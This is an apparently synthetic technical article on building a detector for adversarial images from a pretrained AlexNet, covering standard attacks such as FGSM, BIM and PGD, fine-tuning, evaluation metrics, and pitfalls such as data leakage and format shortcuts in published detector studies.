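# Using a pretrained convolutional network to tell adversarial images from clean ones

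## Adversarial images, pretrained networks and the detector's task

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make an image classifier mislabel it. A person comparing it with the original usually notices no difference. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the name to work by Szegedy and colleagues from around 2014, though researchers had been editing e-mails to fool spam filters since 2004.

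One way to defend a classifier is to leave it unchanged and put a second network, the detector, in front of it. The detector's only task is to label each incoming image as clean (not attacked) or adversarial. The classifier that the attacker wants to fool is called the protected classifier. The detector can start from a pretrained network, one that has already learned to classify photographs. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, is an early and fairly simple example.

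### Perturbation size

Serban and colleagues formally define an adversarial image as a clean image *x*, which a classifier *f* correctly labels *y*, plus the smallest perturbation that makes *f* output a different label. A *targeted* attack is designed to produce one particular wrong label, while an *untargeted* attack can produce any wrong label. A *white-box* attacker has access to the whole network, including its weights, while a *black-box* attacker can only send it images and see the outputs.

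Practical attacks rarely find the smallest perturbation, and some of the images they produce don't fool the classifier. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) call every image produced by an attack adversarial, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong. This definition suits a detector because the label depends only on whether an attack produced the image. But it also means that a detection score can include images the classifier would have gotten right.

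Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measure the change to an image in three ways: the number of altered pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance from the original (L2), and the largest change to any one value (L∞). The perturbation size ε is the maximum allowed L∞ change, so every pixel may change by up to ε.

The size of the change that ε allows depends on the scale used for colour values. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. One grey level is then 1/255, or about 0.0039, so ε = 0.004 allows a change of about one level. For example, a red value of 128 becomes 0.502, and the attacker may move it anywhere between 0.498 and 0.506. After rounding back to whole levels, it is 127, 128 or 129. Kurakin and colleagues keep the 0 to 255 scale, so their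 ε of 16 is 0.063 on the 0 to 1 scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give an ε of 0.007 for a famous misclassified ImageNet picture, which is also one grey level on the input scale of the network they attacked.

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models for Cancer Imaging*, attacked three networks that judge whether a scan shows a malignancy. Perturbations of about one grey level (ε = 0.004) cut accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT scans, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI. All three results are far below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

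Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a sum. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies *n* input values by weights of average magnitude *m* and adds up the results. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε·*m*·*n*. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 0.004, changes too small to see in any pixel add up to a large increase of about 602*m*. Random noise of the same size changes the total far less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

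### Three attacks: FGSM, BIM and PGD

The attacker uses a gradient to find which way to push each pixel. The gradient measures how a loss *J*(*x*, *y*) changes with each pixel of the image *x*, and the loss is large when the network gives the true label *y* a low probability. Training a network also uses the gradient of a loss, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

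$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient and discards its size, so a pixel that strongly affects the loss and one that barely affects it both move by exactly ε.

Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the step with a smaller size α and corrects the result each time:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_n + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y))\big)$$

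Clipping limits each pixel's change to ε and keeps its value within the valid range. α was set to one grey level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps at ε = 8. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the top-1 accuracy of the Inception v3 network even at ε = 2. The iterative attacks caused more misclassifications than FGSM, with finer perturbations.

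Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, has almost the same rule:

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_n + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y))\big)$$

Here Π is a projection, which returns the nearest permitted image. When the limit caps the change to each pixel, projection is the same as clipping, and the practical difference from BIM is that Mądry and colleagues start from random points inside the permitted region. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 such points. The final losses were tightly clustered, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

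A targeted attack replaces *y* with the target label and the plus sign with a minus, because the attacker wants to lower the loss for that label.

### Four losses

All three of those attacks use the sign of one particular loss. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, whose experiments include an AlexNet detector, compared four choices, all in targeted attacks. Their general step is

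$$x_{n+1} = \zeta(x_n + \alpha P_n)$$

where ζ keeps the image valid and *P* is the direction of change. Only *P* differs from loss to loss.

Some notation first. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit *Z*ₖ. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{Z_k}}{\sum_m e^{Z_m}}$$

**Cross-entropy.** For target class *t* the loss is minus the logarithm of the target's probability, *J* = −log *p*ₜ. Descending it gives

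$$P = -\nabla_x J = \sum_{m \neq t} p_m \, (\nabla_x Z_t - \nabla_x Z_m)$$

Minimising cross-entropy raises the target's logit and lowers every other logit, each in proportion to its class's current probability. At the start, when the classifier is confident of the true class, the change consists almost entirely of lowering that class's logit and raising the target's. Near the end, the other probabilities have shrunk towards zero and *P* shrinks with them, so cross-entropy stops changing the logits once the classifier is confident of the wrong class.

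**Sign of the cross-entropy.** Here *P* = sign(−∇*J*), the direction that a targeted BIM or PGD attack follows. Each pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by an equal step. Taking the sign does not cure the fading gradient, because once the numbers fall below the computer's precision they become zero, and so does their sign. (Ozbulak and colleagues print both cross-entropy directions with a plus in their general formulas, but a targeted attack needs the minus, as in their own statement of BIM.)

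The **logit loss** uses *P* = ∇*Z*ₜ to raise the target's raw score, ignoring the other classes. A logit has no upper bound, so the gradient need not shrink as the score rises.

**Two-class logit loss.** Carlini and Wagner compare the target with its strongest rival:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The loss falls until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, then stays constant. Ozbulak and colleagues set κ = 20. A lead of 20 makes the target about 485 million times as probable as the next most probable class, so the network misclassifies these images with very high confidence. Carlini and Wagner's full attack minimises the squared L2 distance plus *c* times this loss, and searches for a suitable *c* in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a widely used attack library, gives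 an untargeted version that swaps the two logits, so that some other class must score higher than the true one.

The best loss for the attacker depends on how the losses are compared. Carlini and Wagner tried seven objectives and found cross-entropy the worst, with about a factor of three between best and worst. Ozbulak and colleagues forced every loss to add the same amount of perturbation at each step, on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 classifier, and found cross-entropy the fastest. It reached the target label in 55 steps on average, compared with 80 for the logit loss, 95 for the two-class logit loss and 116 for the sign. These results don't really conflict, because Carlini and Wagner had to balance the loss against the distance with one constant *c*, while Ozbulak and colleagues had no distance term. Carlini and Wagner attribute cross-entropy's poor result to the lack of any *c*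 that works throughout the search.

For a detector, the speed matters less than the pattern left in the pixels. The sign spreads the change evenly across pixels and removes occasional large jumps in single pixels, while the other three losses preserve the differences between pixels.

### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every value from the previous layer. The sizes below follow Henry (2025).

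| Layer | Filters or units | Output | After 3 × 3 max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11, stride 4 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 27 × 27 × 96 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 256 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | none |
| Convolution 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | none |
| Convolution 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 6 × 6 × 256 |
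| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | none |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | none |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 units | 1,000 logits | none |

The input is 227 × 227 pixels in three colours. The 2012 paper gives 224, but the first layer's output size would then not be a whole number. Max-pooling keeps the largest response in each small window, which shrinks the map. The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* notes that these windows overlap. It also notes that the network uses ReLU activations, which set negative responses to zero, and dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. Ozbulak and colleagues used the AlexNet from the PyTorch software library, whose layer sizes may not exactly match those in the 2012 paper.

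Two features of this design matter for detection. One is the first layer's stride of 4, which means that it applies its filters only at every fourth pixel in each direction, about one sixteenth of the available positions. Each filter covers 121 pixels, so the filters still cover the whole image, but the layer immediately reduces it to a coarse grid, which looks like a poor start for finding a faint pixel-level pattern. The other is that the three fully connected layers hold more than 58 million of the roughly 60 million weights, while the first convolutional layer has about 35,000.

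ImageNet pretraining gives the network filters that respond to the edges, colours and textures of ordinary photographs, and later layers that combine those responses. A network with random weights would have to learn all this from the detector's own training images. However, the pretrained features may not be the right ones for detecting adversarial images, because learning to tell a dog from a car doesn't require the network to preserve information about a change of one grey level.

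### The detector's task

The task has two classes, so the designer replaces AlexNet's output layer, which produces 1,000 logits, with one that produces two. Softmax converts these logits into probabilities, and the score *s*(*x*) is the estimated probability that image *x* is adversarial. The detector flags the image if *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 when the detector picks the more likely class. The designer can then fine-tune the network, which means training the pretrained weights further on the new task. Alternatively, the designer can use frozen features, which means leaving the weights unchanged and training only a new classifier on the activations, the values that the network's units produce.

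A *standalone* detector takes only the image as input, while an *attached* detector reads the activations of the protected classifier as that classifier processes the image. Serban and colleagues illustrate an attack with two photographs of cars that look alike, the second of which produces activations inside the classifier close to those of a dog. An attached detector can look for that mismatch directly, but it works only with the classifier it reads. A standalone detector can screen images for any classifier, though it cannot determine whether an attack succeeded.

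A detector that uses frozen features is still standalone if those features come from a network other than the classifier it protects. Joel and colleagues protected VGG16 classifiers with five standalone detectors. Two were pretrained networks, and the other three were simpler classifiers that used features from a separate DenseNet-121. The AlexNet detector of Ozbulak and colleagues is also standalone, since it classifies images that they made by attacking a ResNet-50. Neither attached nor standalone detectors are safe by default from an informed attacker, who knows about the detector and tries to deceive the detector and the classifier together.

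### Measuring a detector

The *detection rate* is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of clean images that it flags. Ozbulak and colleagues tested one fine-tuned AlexNet on 5,000 images, half of them clean and half made with the cross-entropy loss. Their rounded percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
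| Adversarial | 750 | 1,750 | 2,500 |
| Clean | 300 | 2,200 | 2,500 |

The detection rate is 750/2,500, or 30%, and the false alarm rate is 300/2,500, or 12%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detector's accuracy on adversarial images and its accuracy on clean images, here (30% + 88%)/2 = 59%, compared with an expected 50% for random guessing.

Plain accuracy is also 59% here, but only because the two classes are the same size. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, this detector's plain accuracy would be about 87%, while a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99%. Their balanced accuracies would still be 59% and 50%.

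All of these figures hold for one threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate over every possible threshold. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Ozbulak and colleagues report only accuracies, which give a single point on each detector's curve. Joining the point in the table to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.59, the same as the balanced accuracy, but the real curve could lie well above those lines.

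## Building the training set and fine-tuning the network

A detector learns from labelled examples of clean and adversarial images. Clean images are easy to find, but making adversarial ones requires attacking a classifier. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, with full access to its weights. They ran four attacks, one for each of the losses described above, on all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, producing 200,000 adversarial images.

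The researchers avoided the much larger ImageNet training set because the networks they planned to fine-tune as detectors had already been trained on it. A network may respond more confidently to photographs it was trained on than to new ones, and a detector shouldn't be able to use that difference.

From these images they built a separate dataset for each attack, and one dataset that combines all four.

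| | One attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, from the ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Clean, from ImageNet-10K | 0 | 150,000 |
| Adversarial | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Used for training | 95,000 | 380,000 |
| Used for testing | 5,000 | 20,000 |

A one-attack dataset pairs each clean photograph with its own adversarial version, with 47,500 pairs for training and 2,500 for testing. The two images in a pair differ only in the perturbation, so recognising the subject doesn't help a detector tell them apart. For example, half of the dog images are clean and half are adversarial.

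The combined dataset has four adversarial versions of each validation photograph, so a detector that labeled every image adversarial would be right 80% of the time. To balance the classes, Ozbulak and colleagues added 150,000 clean photographs from ImageNet-10K, an extended ImageNet collection. They could instead have counted each clean image four times in the loss, which would have balanced the classes without new photographs.

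They report that training on less data than this gave inconsistent results, and they cite an earlier detector whose accuracy was either 0% or 100%. They don't give the perturbation size or the number of steps for the detector's images. In one speed comparison, they ran 250 steps and multiplied each by 0.0005 on the 0 to 1 scale. With the sign of the cross-entropy gradient, that moves each pixel by about an eighth of a grey level per step.

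### Replacing the output layer

Swapping AlexNet's 1,000-class output layer for a two-class one removes nearly all of that layer's parameters. Each logit needs one weight for each of the 4,096 incoming activations plus a bias, which is a constant added at the end. The original layer therefore has

$$4{,}096 \times 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 4{,}097{,}000$$

parameters. A layer with two outputs has

$$4{,}096 \times 2 + 2 = 8{,}194.$$

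In PyTorch the swap takes two lines:

```
net = torchvision.models.alexnet(weights="IMAGENET1K_V1")
net.classifier[6] = torch.nn.Linear(4096, 2)
```

The new layer starts from random weights, while all the other layers keep their weights from ImageNet training. With the layer sizes in the AlexNet table above, replacing the old layer reduces the network from about 62.4 million parameters to 58.3 million. About one in 7,100 of the remaining parameters is in the new layer.

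### The loss and the optimiser

Let *z*ₐ be the logit for "adversarial" and *z*_c the logit for "clean". With only two classes, softmax simplifies and the score becomes

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_a - z_c)}}$$

Only the difference between the two logits affects the score, so the 8,194 parameters do the work of 4,097.

Let *t* be 1 for an adversarial image and 0 for a clean one. The two-class cross-entropy loss over *N* images is

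$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ t_i \ln s(x_i) + (1 - t_i) \ln\big(1 - s(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

For example, an adversarial image with a score of 0.9 adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the sum, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. A detector that gives every image a score of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the training log shows a detector's loss on new images staying above 0.69, its loss would be lower if it gave every image a score of 0.5.

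Each training step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on a small batch of images, then moves each weight slightly against its gradient. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Ozbulak and colleagues trained each network with the settings from the paper that introduced it. They also tried Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, with learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. Their Adam runs used a weight decay of 0.0001, which pulls the weights towards zero.

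They trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) unless the original paper gave another number. Over 100 epochs, the network processes 9.5 million images for one attack and 38 million for all four, counting repeats.

A good learning rate for a pretrained network is hard to guess. The new layer starts with random weights, so the gradients it sends back to the earlier layers are erratic at first, and a high rate can wipe out useful filters before the new layer has settled. A very low rate may leave those filters almost unchanged. It therefore makes sense to try rates that span a factor of 100, as Ozbulak and colleagues did.

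### Fine-tuning against frozen features

Ozbulak and colleagues don't mention freezing any layers, so training presumably adjusted all 58 million parameters. If the earlier layers are frozen instead, each image has to pass through AlexNet only once. The researcher stores the 4,096 activations per image that reach the new last layer and trains only that layer on them. For 95,000 images, the stored activations take up about 1.6 gigabytes, and training on them is fast.

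Frozen features also make training more predictable. Fitting one layer on fixed activations is logistic regression, whose loss has no poor local minima, so repeated runs should reach nearly the same solution. This is not guaranteed when fine-tuning the whole network.

Frozen features can also work with far fewer images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) includes a simple detector built on the frozen activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The detector averages the activations of clean and adversarial training images separately, then gives a new image the label of the closer average. For each dataset, it used 800 clean and 100 adversarial training images. Its precision (the share of flagged images that are adversarial) was nearly perfect on new images from the same dataset but fell to about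 70% on other datasets.

The main argument against freezing AlexNet is that its coarse first layer and object-recognition features may discard evidence of the perturbation. The attacks were also aimed at a ResNet-50, so they may not change AlexNet's activations much. If a perturbation hardly changes the 4,096 activations, or changes them differently in every photograph, no output layer can detect it. Fine-tuning can make the early filters respond to the perturbation. Ozbulak and colleagues didn't train a frozen version for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much fine-tuning helps AlexNet.

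Joel and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison on cancer scans. On CT and mammograms, both pretrained networks they fine-tuned as detectors beat all three simple classifiers trained on DenseNet-121 features. On brain MRI, logistic regression on those features beat both networks under every attack. A shortage of data doesn't explain why fine-tuning did worse on MRI, because the MRI set was the largest of the three, with 4,000 lesions compared with 2,600 on CT and 1,696 on mammograms.

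There are also methods in between. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, froze CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders that had learned from 400 million captioned images. They then added a small trainable network, an adapter, after the image encoder. If *f* is the frozen feature vector, the adapter computes

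$$f^{*} = \alpha \, \mathrm{ReLU}(f W_1) W_2 + (1 - \alpha) f$$

and training changes only the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂. The constant α sets how much of the new signal to mix in. With 0.59 million trainable parameters, the adapter reached 99.8% accuracy on FGSM images of faces, compared with 97.9% for a ResNet-18 with 11.18 million.

This is limited evidence for freezing, because CLIP's image encoder is much larger than a ResNet-18 and was trained on far more images. Its better features alone could explain the gain. It is also unclear which images Zhang and colleagues used for this comparison. They report a test set of 1,999 clean and 8,000 adversarial faces, the same numbers as in their training set, but elsewhere they describe a test set of 106,344 images.

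For AlexNet, fine-tuning looks like the better choice when tens of thousands of pairs are available. The frozen version is still worth training first because it takes little compute. If fine-tuning then doesn't do better than the frozen version, the learning rate is probably wrong.

### Versions of one photograph on both sides of the split

A detector can do well on its test set without having learned to recognise attacks, for example when the test images are near copies of images it trained on.

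Suppose a researcher attacks 10,000 photographs with BIM and PGD at three strengths each, pools the results with the originals, and splits the 70,000 images at random. Almost every test image then has other versions of the same photograph in the training set. BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack, so their perturbations of one photograph may be similar. A large network can memorise the PGD version during training and recognise the BIM version in the test. The researcher will mistake this for an ability to detect attacks on new photographs.

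The photographs should be split into training and test sets before any adversarial images are made from them. Joel and colleagues did this, making one set of adversarial images from their training scans and another from their test scans. With medical images, all images from one patient should also go in the same set, because images of two different lesions may still come from the same scanner and show much of the same surrounding tissue. Joel and colleagues' 4,000 brain lesions came from 831 patients. They describe a two-to-one split of each dataset but don't say whether they split by patient.

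Ozbulak and colleagues do not make this error in their one-attack experiments. Their training set contains 47,500 photographs and the adversarial versions of those same photographs, so the 2,500 adversarial test images must come from the 2,500 photographs left for testing.

Their combined dataset is less certain. They split its 400,000 images "in a stratified way", which normally means that the classes have the same proportions on both sides, and they don't mention keeping versions together. If they assigned images one at a time, each version had a 95% chance of landing in the training set. An adversarial test image has four other versions, counting the clean original, so the chance that at least one of them was in the training set is

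$$1 - 0.05^4 \approx 99.999\%.$$

Practically every adversarial test image would then show a photograph that the detector had already seen.

### Different sizes, files and sources for the two classes

Adversarial images go through more processing than clean ones, and a detector can learn to recognize that processing instead of the attack. Mismatched image sizes can easily cause this error. An attack works at the classifier's input size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so the researcher saves the adversarial images at that size. The clean photographs keep their original size, perhaps 500 × 375. A common loading routine then resizes every image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, and cuts out the central 224 × 224. This shrinks the clean photographs and enlarges the adversarial ones. Enlarging blurs an image slightly, so the detector can score well by picking out blurred images.

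File formats cause similar trouble. JPEG files discard some fine detail to save space, while PNG files preserve every pixel value. The clearest evidence comes from the related task of detecting AI-generated pictures. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied the GenImage dataset. Its natural photographs are JPEG files from ImageNet, mostly at quality 96 out of 100, and its generated pictures are PNG files. They trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage to test whether the detectors learned to recognise JPEG compression.

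Compressing the generated pictures made the detectors more likely to call them natural, possibly because compression destroyed traces left by the generator. Photographs of real faces have no such traces, but compressing them had the same effect. One detector correctly called 80% of the photographs natural when they were uncompressed, 95% at JPEG quality 95, and 100% at quality 60. The detector must therefore have been treating compression as a sign of a natural image.

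Image size also affected detection. A detector trained on generated pictures of 128 × 128 pixels recognised most natural photographs, but did worse on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. When Grommelt and colleagues gave natural and generated pictures the same compression and similar sizes, accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points. Relying on differences in compression and size had kept the detectors from learning more useful features.

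The effect on the overall score isn't always large. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested scores that need no training on 1,500 images from the same collection. Resaving every image as a JPEG at quality 95 changed the overall AUC by 0.01 or less, but it did change the results on compressed images. Before this correction, heavy compression seemed to improve one score, which used AlexNet features, from 0.740 to 0.762. Afterwards, the apparent improvement was only half as large, and almost all of it came from one generator. A trained detector is more exposed to this problem than these fixed scores, because it learns to use whatever separates the two classes.

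ImageNet photographs are JPEG files. If a researcher saves the attacked images as JPEGs too, those images have been compressed twice and the clean ones only once, so the detector may learn to recognize the extra compression instead of the attack. Saving every image again at one JPEG quality would treat the classes equally, but compression can also damage the perturbation that the detector is supposed to find. It is safer to crop and resize the clean photographs first, save them as PNG files, attack those files, and save the results as PNG files too.

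A simple control will catch most mistakes of this kind. The researcher repeats the whole procedure with ε = 0, so that the "adversarial" images go through every step except the perturbation, and trains a detector to tell them from the clean ones. Its balanced accuracy on new photographs should be close to 50%. If it is clearly higher, the files contain a clue other than the perturbation.

Ozbulak and colleagues don't describe the file formats or the resizing, so either error is possible. They may have kept all the images in memory and treated them alike, in which case no difference would arise.

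The two classes can also come from different collections. Zhang and colleagues took their clean faces from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, but ran their attacks on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of it. In their conclusion, they call the adversarial faces "counterparts" of the clean ones, so their description isn't entirely consistent. A detector could separate these classes partly by how each collection was processed. But when they trained theirs on FGSM images, its accuracy on another attack rose from 94.5% at the weaker of two strengths to 99.7% at the stronger. The attacked images came from the same collection at both strengths, so the detector must also have been responding to the perturbation.

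The combined dataset of Ozbulak and colleagues has a similar weakness, caused by the 150,000 photographs added to balance the classes. These photographs, from ImageNet-10K, are all clean, while four out of five images based on the validation set are adversarial. A detector that could only tell which collection a photograph came from could therefore reach 87.5% accuracy by flagging everything from the validation set. It would correctly classify all 200,000 adversarial images and 150,000 of the 200,000 clean ones.

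AlexNet's 72% accuracy on the combined dataset gives no sign that it used this shortcut. Four of the five networks scored above 87.5%, so the shortcut may have helped them but can't fully account for their results. The one-attack datasets don't contain this shortcut, because both classes come from the same photographs.

### Adversarial images with unrounded pixel values

An attack computes pixel values as decimals, and saving the image rounds them to whole grey levels. If a pixel has a value of 90 and the attack adds 0.0015 on the 0 to 1 scale, the new value is 90.38. The file stores this as 90, so the change disappears. If the attack adds 0.003, the new value is 90.77 and the file stores 91.

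Carlini and Wagner round every pixel to the nearest grey level and count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. Rounding makes their adversarial images slightly worse. When they need to correct this, they search for a better image by changing one pixel value at a time. They found that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, a change of about 25 grey levels, but that they couldn't ignore it for their own attack, which makes much smaller changes.

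*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes the same difficulty from the attacker's side. A real image classifier accepts pixel values as whole numbers and converts them to decimals internally. An attacker who works with the decimals has to convert them back to whole numbers before submitting the image, so the classifier receives a slightly different image from the one the attacker tested.

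Testing a detector on unrounded images is unrealistic in two ways. The clean images contain only multiples of 1/255 and the adversarial images contain values in between, so a one-line program could tell them apart perfectly without using any information about attacks. It isn't clear whether a convolutional network would learn such a rule. The test may also include perturbations too small to survive being saved to a file, in which case the detector is credited with catching attacks that nobody could deliver.

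Ozbulak and colleagues keep pixel values between 0 and 1 and don't mention rounding. If they used the step multiplier of 0.0005 for the detector's images, the sign attack would have to move a pixel at least four steps in one direction for the change to survive rounding. The other losses change some pixels much less than others, and rounding would erase many of the small changes. It would probably affect the cross-entropy images most, since attacks using that loss required the least total perturbation in L2 distance.

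AlexNet detected only 30% of the cross-entropy images, so if unrounded pixel values distinguish them from clean images, AlexNet made little use of that difference. ResNet-152, the deepest network in the comparison, detected 94% of them. Repeating the experiment with rounded images would show how much of that result depends on changes smaller than half a grey level.

### Choosing the best run on the test set

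Ozbulak and colleagues trained each network several times with different settings and reported the run with the highest accuracy on the test set. This slightly overstates the network's accuracy, because the best run's score is partly due to luck.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. An accuracy of 59% on 5,000 images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points.}$$

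They tried at least four settings: the original ones and three learning rates with Adam. If all four runs were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about one standard error above its true accuracy. Also picking the best of 100 epochs within each run could raise the bias to about two points. Every run was tested on the same images, so the errors were not independent and the true bias is probably smaller. It is far too small to explain the gap between AlexNet's 59% on cross-entropy images and ResNet-152's 95%, but it could change the order of two networks a point apart.

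Unstable training is a bigger concern. If some runs fail and others succeed, the best run shows what the method can achieve, but someone who trains the detector once may get a much worse result. Ozbulak and colleagues don't report how much their runs varied.

The usual solution is to choose the settings on a third set of photographs, called the validation set. (The term here doesn't refer to the ImageNet validation set.) For example, 50,000 photographs could be split into 45,000 for training, 2,500 for choosing between runs, and 2,500 for a single final test. Zhang and colleagues set their detection thresholds on a 10% validation subset. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* also sets its threshold on separate images, 100 clean ones from each dataset. However, it chose which layers to read and how many features to count using preliminary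 tests of transfer from natural to medical images, and its main results include transfer between those same two kinds of image.

### A frozen ResNet with 102 outputs

In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) build a detector on frozen features. They freeze all but the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 and replace that layer with one that has 102 outputs. They train the new layer by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, momentum of 0.9 and four images per batch. To make the detector, they copy the first two rows of the trained layer into a new two-class layer.

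Each row of the layer holds the weights for one class. A ResNet-18 passes 512 activations to its last layer, so the 102-class layer has 52,326 parameters and the two copied rows have 1,026. Copying the rows is harmless if the first two classes were "clean" and "adversarial" during training, because the two logits keep their values and the detector ignores the other hundred. But Sharawy and colleagues describe training "on 100 classes" and don't say what the 102 outputs stand for. If there were 100 kinds of object followed by "clean" and "adversarial", the last two rows would be the ones to copy, and a detector built from the first two would compare one kind of object with another.

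A more basic problem is that their validation set may have contained only three images. They report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) for the first ten epochs of each network, rounded to one decimal place. Only four combinations of values appear in the 20 rows, and all four fit a set with two images from one class and one from the other.

| Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rows | What would produce it with three images |
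|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 15 | The network gives every image the label of the larger class |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The network gives every image the label of the smaller class |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | The network gets one image of the larger class wrong |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | The network gets all three right |

The first two combinations match only if the average precision and F1 exclude any class the network never predicts. Sharawy and colleagues don't state the size of the set, and a somewhat larger one could give the same rounded values. But however the values are interpreted, the network seems to have given every image the same answer in 16 of the 20 rows. With three images, the jumps between 0.7 and 1.0 could come from a single image being classified differently, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

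The reported training accuracies are all 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, which is what a set of five images would produce. For ResNet-50, seven of the ten validation losses are 0.7 or higher, about the same as or worse than the loss of a two-class detector that always outputs 0.5.

Sharawy and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 beats ResNet-18 by 0.04 to 0.06 on every metric and learns more steadily. But in their published validation results, ResNet-18 has the higher average accuracy, 0.79 against 0.66. Both rankings are weak evidence because they come from so few images.

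They also include a table of FGSM attacks at increasing strength, but it shows the damage to a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a scene. The network's mean overlap with the correct regions falls from 1.00 without an attack to 0.48 at ε = 0.02 and 0.10 at ε = 0.10. They give no detection rate for FGSM or any other attack.

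## Accuracy on the kinds of attack used in training

Ozbulak and colleagues trained five pretrained networks on four attacks, one at a time, then tested each detector on new images made with the same attack. Each cell below gives the percentage of clean images the detector passed, the percentage of adversarial images it flagged and, in brackets, its overall accuracy. The numbers in the networks' names are their layer counts.

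| Loss used by the attack | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88 / 30 (59) | 80 / 79 (79) | 94 / 90 (92) | 92 / 90 (91) | 96 / 94 (95) |
| Sign of the cross-entropy | 90 / 94 (92) | 97 / 96 (96) | 98 / 99 (98) | 99 / 99 (99) | 99 / 99 (99) |
| Logit | 94 / 94 (94) | 95 / 96 (95) | 98 / 97 (97) | 98 / 99 (98) | 99 / 99 (99) |
| Two-class logit | 74 / 75 (74) | 90 / 91 (90) | 95 / 96 (95) | 96 / 96 (96) | 98 / 97 (97) |

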